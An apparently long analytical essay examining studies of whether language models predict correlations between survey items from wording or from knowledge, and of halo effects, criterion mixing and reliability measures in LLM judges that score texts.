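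In their own illustration, a text algorithm gives "The lawn is wet" a similarity of 0.80 to "It is raining", 0.73 to "It is snowing" and 0.44 to "The sun is shining". They treat this as a prediction from meaning alone, but the meaning of "It is raining" doesn't include wet grass. People found out that rain wets lawns and wrote about it, and the algorithm picked up the association from their writing. The similarities also don't reliably show which events happen together. "It is raining" and "It is snowing" have the highest similarity, 0.93, although rain and snow usually don't fall at the same time.

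Ravenda and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the items imposes a structure on people's answers, but they also offer the alternative that language models have learned shared psychological knowledge from text. The similarity judgements in Shweder and D'Andrade's research were open to the same two explanations, and in each case both could be true. If embeddings already contain facts about people, a language model that did no better than a wording baseline might still have learned how worry and sleep are related.

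### Training a baseline on people's answers

Hommel and Arslan tried to improve the embedding model that had placed "I keep in the background" so close to "I am the life of the party". They first trained it to recognize opposites, using about 570,000 pairs of sentences labeled as agreeing, contradicting each other or doing neither. For example, "The moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day" had a similarity of 0.46, but they contradict each other, so the new target was −0.46.

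Irrelevant words also distorted the similarities. "I often feel blue" was nearly as close to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" (0.26) as to "I feel that my life lacks direction" (0.28), apparently because of the word "often". Hommel and Arslan therefore trained the model further on the correlations between people's answers to 74,339 pairs of survey items, and called the result SurveyBot3000.

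Researchers tested SurveyBot3000 on items that were not in its training data, first in an existing dataset and then in a new survey. For the new survey, they registered the predicted correlations between items before collecting answers, and they kept 387 participants. The table gives the correlation between the predicted correlations and those found in people's answers. SurveyBot3000's figures include an adjustment for sampling error that raises them by at most 0.04.

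| | Original embedding model | SurveyBot3000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing data, pairs of items | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Existing data, pairs of scales | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| New survey, pairs of items | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| New survey, pairs of scales | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Scales are easier to predict than single items because averaging several items partly cancels out the quirks of individual sentences. The new survey was harder because it covered a wider range of subjects than the training data, which came mostly from personality research. SurveyBot3000 also still got some signs wrong, predicting a positive correlation for 67% of item pairs, compared with 59% in people's answers. Correcting every wrong sign by hand would raise the unadjusted figure for items from 0.57 to 0.68.

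Accuracy varied a lot by subject, with a correlation of 0.75 for pairs of items about work and 0.34 for pairs about social attitudes. Hommel and Arslan point out that the attitude items were less strongly correlated with each other, which left less variation to predict. But wording would probably help least with attitudes anyway, because political views often go together without being worded alike.

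SurveyBot3000 is a wording baseline in the sense that it predicts from the text of the items alone. But it was trained on human answers to learn which kinds of statement go together, and that is much of what language models are supposed to understand. It also can't have looked up the test items in a stored table, because they were not in its training data.

On pairs of scales in the new survey, SurveyBot3000 explained 71% of the variation in human correlations. That is about halfway between Liu and colleagues' untrained baseline (52%) and their language model (92%). The two studies used different questionnaires, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a trained baseline might well have come much closer to the language model.

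### Attitudes that don't sound alike

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) designed a test in which wording would be little help. They asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements about varied social issues, which make 2,016 pairs. Some attitudes were correlated despite having no obvious connection. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58).

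Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a statement and a person's answer to it, then asked it to predict the person's answer to another statement. They repeated this for all five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and correlated the answers they had supplied with the predictions. Across all 2,016 pairs of statements, GPT-4o's correlations matched the human ones at 0.80. For pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.20, the match was still 0.77.

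This is strong evidence that GPT-4o didn't depend on similar wording, but the 0.80 mostly measures whether it knew the direction of each relation. Its correlations clustered near −1 and 1, while the human ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. The clustering follows from the earlier formula, in which a prediction's correlation with an input is the real correlation divided by R. With only one input, R is the size of the real correlation, so the result is always 1 or −1. GPT-4o had to choose whole steps on the scale, but the effect is much the same. For a weak relation, for example, it might predict 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 for the answers 1 to 5, and those predictions would correlate with the answers at 0.89.

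A rater could do as well as GPT-4o did by getting only the direction of each correlation right. Suppose it gave every pair either 1 or −1 and always got the sign right. If the human correlations are normally distributed around zero, its answers would correlate 0.80 with them, because the average absolute value in such a distribution is 0.80 of the standard deviation. Ma and Powell describe the human correlations as roughly normal. GPT-4o surely got some signs wrong, so its estimates probably contained some information about strength as well. But the study is better evidence that GPT-4o could predict the direction of the correlations than that it could predict their strength.

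Ma and Powell also looked for signs that wording biased the estimates. Of the pairs that were less strongly related in people than their wording suggested, GPT-4o ranked 64.0% too high. Of those that were more strongly related than their wording suggested, it ranked 72.1% too low. A bias towards wording would produce this pattern, but so would almost any imperfect ranking. Pairs picked for their weak human correlations are already near the bottom of the human ranking, so mistakes are likely to move them up.

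Predicting individual people's answers is a better test. GPT-4o received a person's real answers to three or eight statements and predicted their answer to another, the target. The statements it received were either the ones most similar to the target or dissimilar ones that correlated most strongly with it in the human data. To estimate how well the target can be predicted from these answers, Ma and Powell also trained a statistical model on the human data for each target. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly correct, compared with 29.4% by chance.

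| Answers supplied | GPT-4o | Trained statistical model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 similar | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 similar | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 dissimilar | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 dissimilar | 41.9% | 45.5% |

If GPT-4o had relied heavily on wording, it should have fallen further behind the statistical model when the statements were dissimilar, but the gap was about four points in every row. However, the researchers helped GPT-4o somewhat by using human data to find the most informative dissimilar statements for it.

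Ma and Powell also look only at the attitudes that the statistical model predicted better from dissimilar statements, of which there were 24 with three answers supplied and 14 with eight. On these attitudes, GPT-4o gained 0.8 and 1.4 points from the dissimilar statements, while the statistical model gained 3.4 and 2.5. They conclude that GPT-4o makes some use of similarity in wording. That may be right, but the comparison favours the statistical model, because some attitudes probably qualified only because that model happened to do well on them.

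### What beating a baseline proves

A model that beats a baseline has some information the baseline lacks, but if the baseline is BERT, the extra information may not amount to much. The same language model would seem to understand much more when compared with BERT's 0.20 on the Big Five items than with the 0.69 from OpenAI's embeddings.

A trained baseline is harder for a language model to beat, but losing to one doesn't prove that the model's understanding is shallow. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted these correlations better than most lay people and academic experts. But when the researchers took the median prediction of each group, the experts and a specialised network called PersonalityMap both beat the general models. The specialised network may have learned more facts about questionnaires, and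 it would be odd to conclude from its success that the experts' knowledge of personality was superficial or that its own was deep.

Removing similar wording is a cleaner approach, but a model could still rely on memorised associations. Climate change and gun control have little in common, yet American newspapers often mention them together as causes of the left. A model could predict the direction of many of Ma and Powell's correlations from a list that marked each of the 64 statements as left-wing, right-wing or neither. It would predict a positive correlation between statements on the same side and a negative one between statements on opposite sides. Such a list is a crude one-factor model, with ideology as the factor, so Ma and Powell have some grounds for saying that GPT-4o captures the latent structure of beliefs. But a model could learn the list from political commentary, and the list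 doesn't explain why people who worry about the climate also dislike guns.

According to ITEdgeNews' *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict human responses study finds*, GPT-4 accurately predicted the correlations between questions in two personality tests it had generated, before anyone had taken them. GPT-4 can't have memorised those results, but it could still have used what it had read about the traits that the questions describe.

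If models learn about dimensions from what people write, they should do worse on dimensions that people seldom write about. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions were relatively abstract, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, and five measured how much they use a part of the body, such as the hands or mouth. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, all now several generations old.

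As a standard, Xu and colleagues used the agreement between one person and another. They counted the cases in which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less well than that:

| Dimensions | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

They also compared how the words relate to one another. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance count too. All four models matched people's distances between words best on the abstract dimensions. For the OpenAI models, the match was only slightly weaker on the sensory dimensions but much weaker on the motor ones. For the Google models, it was much weaker on both, with no clear difference between sensory and motor.

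GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and they improved on their text-only predecessors most on dimensions connected with vision. The strength of that connection accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. The newer models also differed in other ways, so images may not be the only reason. The results fit the idea that models' ratings depend on what their training data covers. They don't favour either explanation, because gaps in the data would make ratings worse whether a model had memorised a table or modelled latent factors.

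## Correlated scores when models judge texts

A model that scores texts can take a shortcut by forming one overall opinion of a text and scoring every criterion to match, as Thorndike suspected army officers did when rating their men. But a judge that assessed each criterion separately would also produce correlated scores, because essays that are good in one way tend to be good in others. For example, a student who reads a lot will probably have both a wider vocabulary and better arguments.

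Suppose vocabulary and argument each have a variance of 1 across a set of essays, and truly correlate at 0.5. A judge measures both perfectly, but adds its general impression of the essay to each score. The impression has a variance of 1 and, for simplicity, is uncorrelated with either quality. Each score then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The covariance of the two scores is 0.5 from the qualities plus 1 from the impression, so their correlation is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

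A judge with no general impression of the text would produce the same 0.75 correlation between scores if the two qualities truly correlated at 0.75. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a separate measure of the qualities, or an experiment that edits one quality of a text without changing the other.

A real impression comes from the text, so it would be related to the text's qualities. If the impression were the average of those qualities, the scores would correlate at 0.85.

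Some extra correlation can make scores more accurate. Suppose the judge has no general impression but reads each quality with random error, also with a variance of 1. Its two readings correlate at only 0.25. But a strong argument is some evidence of a good vocabulary, so the best estimate of each quality uses both readings. These estimates correlate at 0.69, although the qualities themselves correlate at 0.5. Role-played answers exaggerated correlations for a similar reason. So a judge that made good use of how the criteria were related would look a little like a judge with halo. It would make its worst mistakes on unusual texts, such as a brilliant argument in poor English.

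### The verdict and the criteria behind it

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied judges that give an overall verdict as well as criterion scores. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The judge rated the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then chose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria.

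To measure whether the verdict followed from the judge's own criterion scores, the researchers predicted it with a regression:

verdict = constant + weight 1 × correctness + … + weight 5 × style + error

A second version added squares and products of the scores. If the judge reached its verdict by combining its criterion scores in a fixed way, the better of the two regressions should explain nearly all the variation in the verdicts. It often explained much less:

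| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with written reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with written reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without | 87% to 90.5% |

The scores for most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges barely distinguish the criteria.

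The 90.5% means that DeepSeek's verdicts had little to do with its criterion scores, at least as the regression combined them. It is not evidence of halo. Strong halo could produce correlations of 0.93, but if one impression determined all five criterion scores, it should also determine the verdict, and the scores would then predict the verdict very well.

The regression could miss a real connection because it used the same weights for every query, while the prompt asked the judge to consider which criteria mattered most for each task. If correctness and style were unrelated, and a judge based its verdict entirely on correctness for half the queries and entirely on style for the rest, the regression would explain only half the variation even though every verdict followed from the scores. Varying weights can't account for the whole result, though. If the two scores correlated at 0.93 within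 single comparisons, it would hardly matter which one the judge used, and the regression would miss less than 4% of the variation. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the high correlations mostly reflect models' average scores, because averaging over hundreds of queries cancels much of the noise in single comparisons.

Formatting may also have contributed. When the researchers' software couldn't extract a score, it recorded "no preference". This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores in the runs without reasoning, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) later reused the measure in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* and wrote that high values generally reflect weaknesses in a benchmark's design rather than the failures of a particular judge.

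The correlations above 0.93 are weak evidence of halo too, because they depend on which models the judges compared. One pool ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model that would do badly on nearly everything. Suppose correctness and style each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5 among models of similar ability. If differences in general ability add 6 to both variances and to the covariance, the correlation rises to 6.5 / 7, or about 0.93, without any halo.

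Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. They take this as a sign that joint scoring didn't cause the problems. However, the models were so unequal that almost any change in the scoring method would probably have left the ranking much the same.

### Estimating halo from what is left over

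Separating halo from real quality requires an estimate of what each score should have been. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used such estimates to audit 12 judges from four providers. The judges scored 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and the rest were in English. Sunkavalli pre-registered the main analyses, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

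The Brazilian essays receive separate scores for five competencies. Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, to all the raters' scores together. It estimates one overall quality for each essay, a severity for each rater and a difficulty for each competency, and predicts every score from them. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. A judge that scores an essay unusually high across the board will have positive residuals on all five competencies, or negative ones if it scores the essay unusually low. Sunkavalli estimates halo as the correlation between a judge's residuals on two competencies, averaged over all ten pairs.

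The judges' raw scores had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli doesn't treat these as halo because they mostly reflect real differences between essays. Halo is measured by the correlations between residuals, which averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. A judge's agreement with human scores gave little indication of its halo. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a halo of 0.49 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.16, but their total scores correlated with the human totals at 0.50 and 0.53.

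Sunkavalli compared the judges with people. The Brazilian data don't identify individual raters, so the comparison used trained raters who had scored two of the English sets. Their average halo was 0.15. The judges exceeded this by just over the 0.10 margin set in the pre-registered rule. But the human average combined two very different results, 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The comparison also mixed languages, essays and scoring criteria.

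In a further check, 11 of the judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and Sunkavalli fitted one model to everyone's scores on each set. This reversed the result:

| Halo estimate | Eleven judges | Two trained raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First English set | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

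On both sets, no model judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human rater. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result and regards the question as unresolved.

### Why the same raters had different halo

The human raters' scores were the same in both comparisons, but their halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. This happened because the model estimates an essay's quality from whichever raters it includes, so a different set of raters changes the residuals.

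Suppose one rater gives an essay 5 on every trait and another gives it 3. A model fitted to these two raters estimates the essay's quality as their average, 4, so their residuals on every trait are +1 and −1. If eleven more raters also give the essay 3 on every trait, the average falls to about 3.15, and the residuals become about +1.85 for the first rater and −0.15 for the second.

Across many essays, halo looks weaker in a small panel because each rater's impression pulls the estimated quality further towards it. Suppose, in a simplified version of the model, that there are four traits and that each rater's general impression has the same variance as the random error in each score. The residuals then correlate at 0.27 in a panel of two raters and at 0.47 in a panel of thirteen, though the raters are equally prone to halo in both.

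The larger panel may also give the wrong answer, because this method counts any consistent disagreement with the panel as halo. If the human raters rewarded originality and the judges didn't, an original essay would get higher human scores than predicted on every trait, and the human raters would appear to have halo even if they were right. If all the judges gave long essays higher scores, the statistical model would treat length as part of an essay's quality, and this shared bias would disappear from their residuals. With eleven judges and two people, the estimated quality mostly reflects the judges' scores. So the second comparison is only weak evidence that judges have less halo than people, though it does remove the reason for thinking that they have more.

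### One call or several

A common recommendation is to score each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge can't adjust one score to fit another. Sunkavalli tested this on 125 of the Brazilian essays with six of the cheaper judges. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. The test wasn't pre-registered, and a limit on answer length kept the judges from reasoning in writing before scoring.

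It makes sense that separate calls would reduce halo without removing it. A judge's overall assessment of an essay varies somewhat from call to call. In a joint call, this random variation can shift all five scores together, while in separate calls it affects each score independently. But a feature of the text that improves the judge's assessment in every call will still raise every score.

Other work confirms that criteria scored together affect one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B judge medical conversations on up to ten yes-or-no criteria each, scored either jointly or separately. The two methods agreed on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. That figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because 89% of individual verdicts matched, and at that rate ten independent verdicts would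 all match only about 30% of the time. Repeating the same call gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so random variation between calls explains little of the difference. But the changes aren't necessarily a halo effect, which would require verdicts on different criteria to become more alike. Reordering the criteria could also change a verdict.

Less halo also doesn't guarantee more accurate scores. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive judges on nine sets of texts with human scores, using both methods. Of the 27 comparisons, 23 showed no significant difference in accuracy. Joint scoring was about five points worse in two of the others and about six points better in the remaining two, which both used essays by English learners.

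Part of the gain on the learners' essays may have come from more lenient scoring. The judges scored these essays too low, and joint scoring brought two of the judges closer to the human scores. One of the two, GPT-5.6 Luna, went from 1.28 levels too low to 1.05. Its accuracy rose on syntax, vocabulary and phrasing but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. Accuracy on each criterion is therefore weak evidence of whether a judge has the relations between criteria right.

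A judge can distinguish its criteria well and still get the relations between them wrong. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, with a separate prompt for each. They measured how closely the scores on each pair of criteria agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical scores and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha averaged 0.45 for crowd workers, who seemed to apply one overall notion of quality, and 0.05 for experts. The two models separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts, but in a different pattern.

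The experts' scores formed two pairs, coherence with relevance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52) and consistency with fluency (0.43), while agreement across the pairs was slightly negative. This grouping may partly reflect how high the scores were rather than what the dimensions mean. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls when two sets of scores differ in level, and the summaries scored very high on both consistency and fluency. The models scored fluency much lower than the experts did, which alone could explain why consistency and fluency did not pair up in the models' scores.

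### Strengths and weaknesses within one essay

Researchers usually validate a judge by correlating its scores on each criterion with human scores across many texts. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, show why this is a weak test of whether the judge tells the criteria apart. They used 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English, with human scores for overall quality and ten specific aspects. When they asked models for only an overall score, it still correlated strongly with the human scores for complexity, logic and willingness to communicate.

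They propose comparing each aspect's score with the same essay's average instead. A judge then has to identify what a writer does relatively well or badly. In the example of vocabulary and argument, the general impression raised both scores by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes it. A judge that knows only an essay's overall level has no real differences to report. The test therefore measures whether a judge has separate information about each aspect, whether or not its scores also show a halo effect.

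On this test, three language models tended to identify relative weaknesses better than a single human rater on several aspects, while the human rater was better at identifying relative strengths. The models were at a disadvantage because the single rater was always one of the 12 people, the most consistent of 80, whose scores formed the reference. The results suggest that the models' scores contained some information about specific aspects beyond a general impression. The reference scores may contain halo too, because the raters had to give an overall score before scoring the aspects, but any halo that raised or lowered all the aspects equally would cancel out.

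### What reliability figures describe

Reliability figures can also mislead, because halo can raise them. In the example of vocabulary and argument, adding the general impression raises Cronbach's alpha from 0.67 to 0.86, even though it makes each score a less accurate measure of the quality it is named after.

The figures also depend on the texts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. For the 180 answers with usable output, the judge got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. The version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so the low value doesn't show that the judge was unreliable.

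Alpha was low because whether an answer covered one point was only weakly related to whether it covered the others. Alpha is high when some answers cover nearly every point and others almost none, because covering one point then predicts covering the rest. When all the answers are about equally complete, alpha is close to zero however accurate the judge is. Zhu simulated judges with the same 4.7% error rate, varying only how much the answers differed in completeness, and alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

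*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a different reliability measure with the same weakness. It reports reliabilities of 0.40 to 0.68 for judging the coherence of chatbot replies, and mostly higher ones for judging their helpfulness and complexity. According to Zhu, the paper treats any model with a figure under 0.7 as basically unfit for judging. But the coherence figures might be low simply because most of the replies were about equally coherent.

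Feuer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing the alphas of four judges on the same benchmark. Zhu points out that the judge with the highest alpha may still not be the most accurate, because errors that cluster within an answer can raise alpha. This happened with Claude Haiku. Nearly all its mistakes credited answers with points they didn't contain, and some answers had several of these mistakes. If the same number of mistakes had been scattered at random, alpha would have averaged 0.47, but the clustering brought it back up to 0.52. The average correlation between points was 0.098 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, partly because two kinds of error cancelled out.

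## Experiments that change one thing at a time

An experimenter can test whether an essay's vocabulary affects a judge's score for its argument by swapping some of the words for plainer ones, leaving the argument alone, and asking for new scores. If the argument score falls by more than it normally varies between calls, the change in vocabulary must have caused it.

Suppose a news summary starts with 5 out of 5 for grammar, readability and agreement with the article. The table gives made-up figures for how far each score falls after each of three edits.

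| Rater | Edit | Grammar | Readability | Agreement with article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps dimensions apart | Wrong verb forms | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| | Sentences out of order | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| | A false date | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Follows a general impression | Wrong verb forms | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| | Sentences out of order | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| | A false date | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

When the verb forms are wrong, the rater that keeps dimensions apart lowers its scores for both grammar and readability. This is correct, because bad grammar makes a text harder to read. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which criteria depend on which. For the rater that follows a general impression, each edit makes the whole summary look worse, so all three scores fall. They fall in the same proportions in every row, with grammar falling most even when the only fault is a false date.

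Some spillover is compatible with good judgement. The judge in the earlier example reads vocabulary and argument with random error and makes the best use of both readings. If an edit lowers its vocabulary reading by one point, its estimate of vocabulary falls by 0.47 and its estimate of argument by 0.13. The judge has no information that the essay was edited, so it makes the same estimates as it would for an unedited essay with the same readings.

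Edits can change more than intended. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) used a language model to damage essays on one criterion at a time. One version was meant to contain only spelling and punctuation errors, but it also lost the capital letters at the start of sentences, which a judge might treat as a fault in grammar.

### Eighteen edits and eleven criteria

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) fills in a large table of this kind for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a smaller model trained for judging. The researchers had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores on different criteria correlated with each other more strongly than human experts' scores did. They compiled definitions of 11 criteria from about 300 papers and arranged the criteria in a tree, so that an edit to grammar should also affect fluency and readability.

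The researchers then made 18 kinds of edit to each of 1,000 texts, most of which were summaries or paraphrases. GPT-4 produced 14 of the 18 kinds, following handwritten examples. Forty people compared edited texts with the originals. When they were given detailed definitions, their judgements of which criteria an edit should affect matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases. This check used only four of the 1,000 texts. It also doesn't show how far a score should fall, because the annotators said only which version was better.

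The next table shows some results for GPT-3.5, which scored texts from 1 to 5 and gave the originals about 5. Each number is the average fall in a score, with the targeted criterion in bold.

| Edit | Grammar | Simplicity | Coherence | No contradiction of source | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | **0.80** | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
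| Sentences swapped | 0.17 | 0.06 | **0.15** | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Facts contradicted | 2.78 | 2.54 | 2.91 | **3.68** | 2.52 |
| Sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | **0.11** |

GPT-3.5 lowered grammar scores from about 5 to about 2.2 when texts contradicted their source, even though the texts were still grammatical. Spelling mistakes lowered the score for consistency with the source by more than a point, although they introduced no contradictions. Swapping sentences reduced coherence by only 0.15, and deleting a sentence reduced informativeness by only 0.11, though both scores should have fallen further.

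A single general impression can't explain these results, because the rows would then be multiples of one another. Spelling mistakes lowered the grammar score three times as much as the contradiction score, while contradicted facts lowered the grammar score only three quarters as much as the contradiction score. Hu and colleagues suggest that models have a default way of judging text that is very sensitive to grammar and contradictions, and that this affects their scores on every criterion. The same pattern appeared when the prompt named no criterion, which supports this explanation. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion brought slight, unstable improvements.

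GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall. When a sentence was deleted, GPT-4 lowered its rating of overall quality by 0.77, compared with 0.10 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats this mixing of criteria as a problem of discriminant validity.

### Newer judges

A similar experiment from November 2026 had more encouraging results, though it used a different kind of judge. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five probes on the internal activations of the open model Qwen3-4B. The probes learned to reproduce two larger models' scores for accuracy, instruction-following, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to tone and context. A language model then made 200 good answers worse on one dimension at a time, and people checked and corrected the edits.

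Each edit lowered its target more than any other score. If one impression had driven all five scores, the same score would have fallen the most each time, so the probes must distinguish the dimensions to some extent. Wang and colleagues call the scores "causally faithful", which is too strong. Damaging clarity lowered clarity by 0.93 and compliance by 0.86, but damaging compliance lowered compliance by only 0.63. Some unclear answers may also have broken instructions about format, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. Making an answer inaccurate also lowered its accuracy score by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

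A single edit can raise some scores and lower others. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored research proposals labeled as either their own work or another source's. The label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility. A general impression that a proposal is good would have raised all three. Perhaps the judges expect novel ideas to be harder to carry out, so whatever made a proposal seem more novel also made it seem less feasible. If so, they applied a learned relation between dimensions even though the proposal hadn't changed.

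Some criteria, such as the relevance of a summary, are hard to change without changing others. Li and Chaturvedi (2026) therefore used unedited texts in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*. For each criterion, they took texts with the same human score and divided them into two groups. In the first group, the human scores on the other criteria were similar to that score, and in the second they were quite different from it. A judge whose score on one criterion isn't influenced by the others should agree with people equally well in both groups.

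All ten models tested did significantly worse on some criteria when the human scores diverged. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, did worse on all four criteria for news summaries. Larger models were more accurate but didn't consistently have smaller gaps. Again, telling models to ignore the other criteria didn't consistently help.

Errors in the human scores could contribute to these gaps. If a text scores high for relevance and low for everything else, the high score is more likely than most to be a mistake, and even a perfect judge would disagree with a mistaken score. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed about equally well in both groups, so such errors are less likely to be the main cause. But their method can't distinguish halo from a judge that sensibly uses one quality as evidence of another.

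### Staying put and moving

Most experiments on judges have tested only whether they ignore irrelevant changes. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. Rewriting the answer that judges had rejected changed their preference about 35% of the time when they had to choose between two answers, but only 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately.

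Separate scores are therefore steadier, but a judge could also be steady because it barely distinguishes between answers. A judge that gave every answer the same score would never change its preference. Repeating a judgement doesn't expose such problems either. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, two of which gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but strongly favoured answers in one position. For the worse of the two, one position won about 69% of the time, even though the judge saw every pair in both orders.

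Chen and colleagues' study of overreaching scientific claims measured both invariance, the probability that a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter, and sensitivity, the probability that it changes its verdict after an edit that should. Averaged over the seven judges, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319.

They prove that neither invariance nor sensitivity limits the other. If a judge keeps its verdict with probability s after an irrelevant edit and changes it with probability r after a relevant one, s and r can each take any value from 0 to 1, because the two rules apply to different inputs. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse.

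The proof concerns logical possibility and assumes a judge that knows which edits matter. For a real judge that gives grades, the cut-off that turns a grade into a verdict usually links the two numbers. Moving it can make the judge more sensitive but less steady. Chen and colleagues therefore asked every judge for a grade and chose a cut-off for each judge that kept invariance at 0.90 or above.

One model wrote the edits, another checked them, and the judges came from different model families. Three people then decided independently whether each edit made a claim go further beyond its evidence. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to do this. The researchers dropped two kinds of supposedly irrelevant edit, both of which lengthened the sentence, because the three people disagreed about them too often.

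Some of the relevant edits widened a claim's scope to cover more cases, as when "this basin" became "all basins". The others increased a claim's strength, making it more definite about the same cases, as when "may improve" became "improves".

| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
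| One observation restated as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Conditions removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Irrelevant | 8.4% |
| More formal style | Irrelevant | 5.3% |
| Different formatting | Irrelevant | 2.9% |

The judges' average sensitivity was 0.383 to overreach in scope and 0.262 to overreach in strength. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope, though for one the difference was only 0.003. Sentence length doesn't seem to explain this. The edits to scope tended to lengthen sentences, and the judges graded longer sentences slightly higher, which would have made overreach in scope harder to detect. It is less clear that the edits should be divided into scope and strength. The judges noticed the removal of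 conditions, a change of strength, more often than two of the changes of scope, and another grouping of the seven edits fitted the results somewhat better.

The paper's abstract also says that asking for accuracy pushes scope and strength in opposite directions, but the researchers didn't run that experiment.

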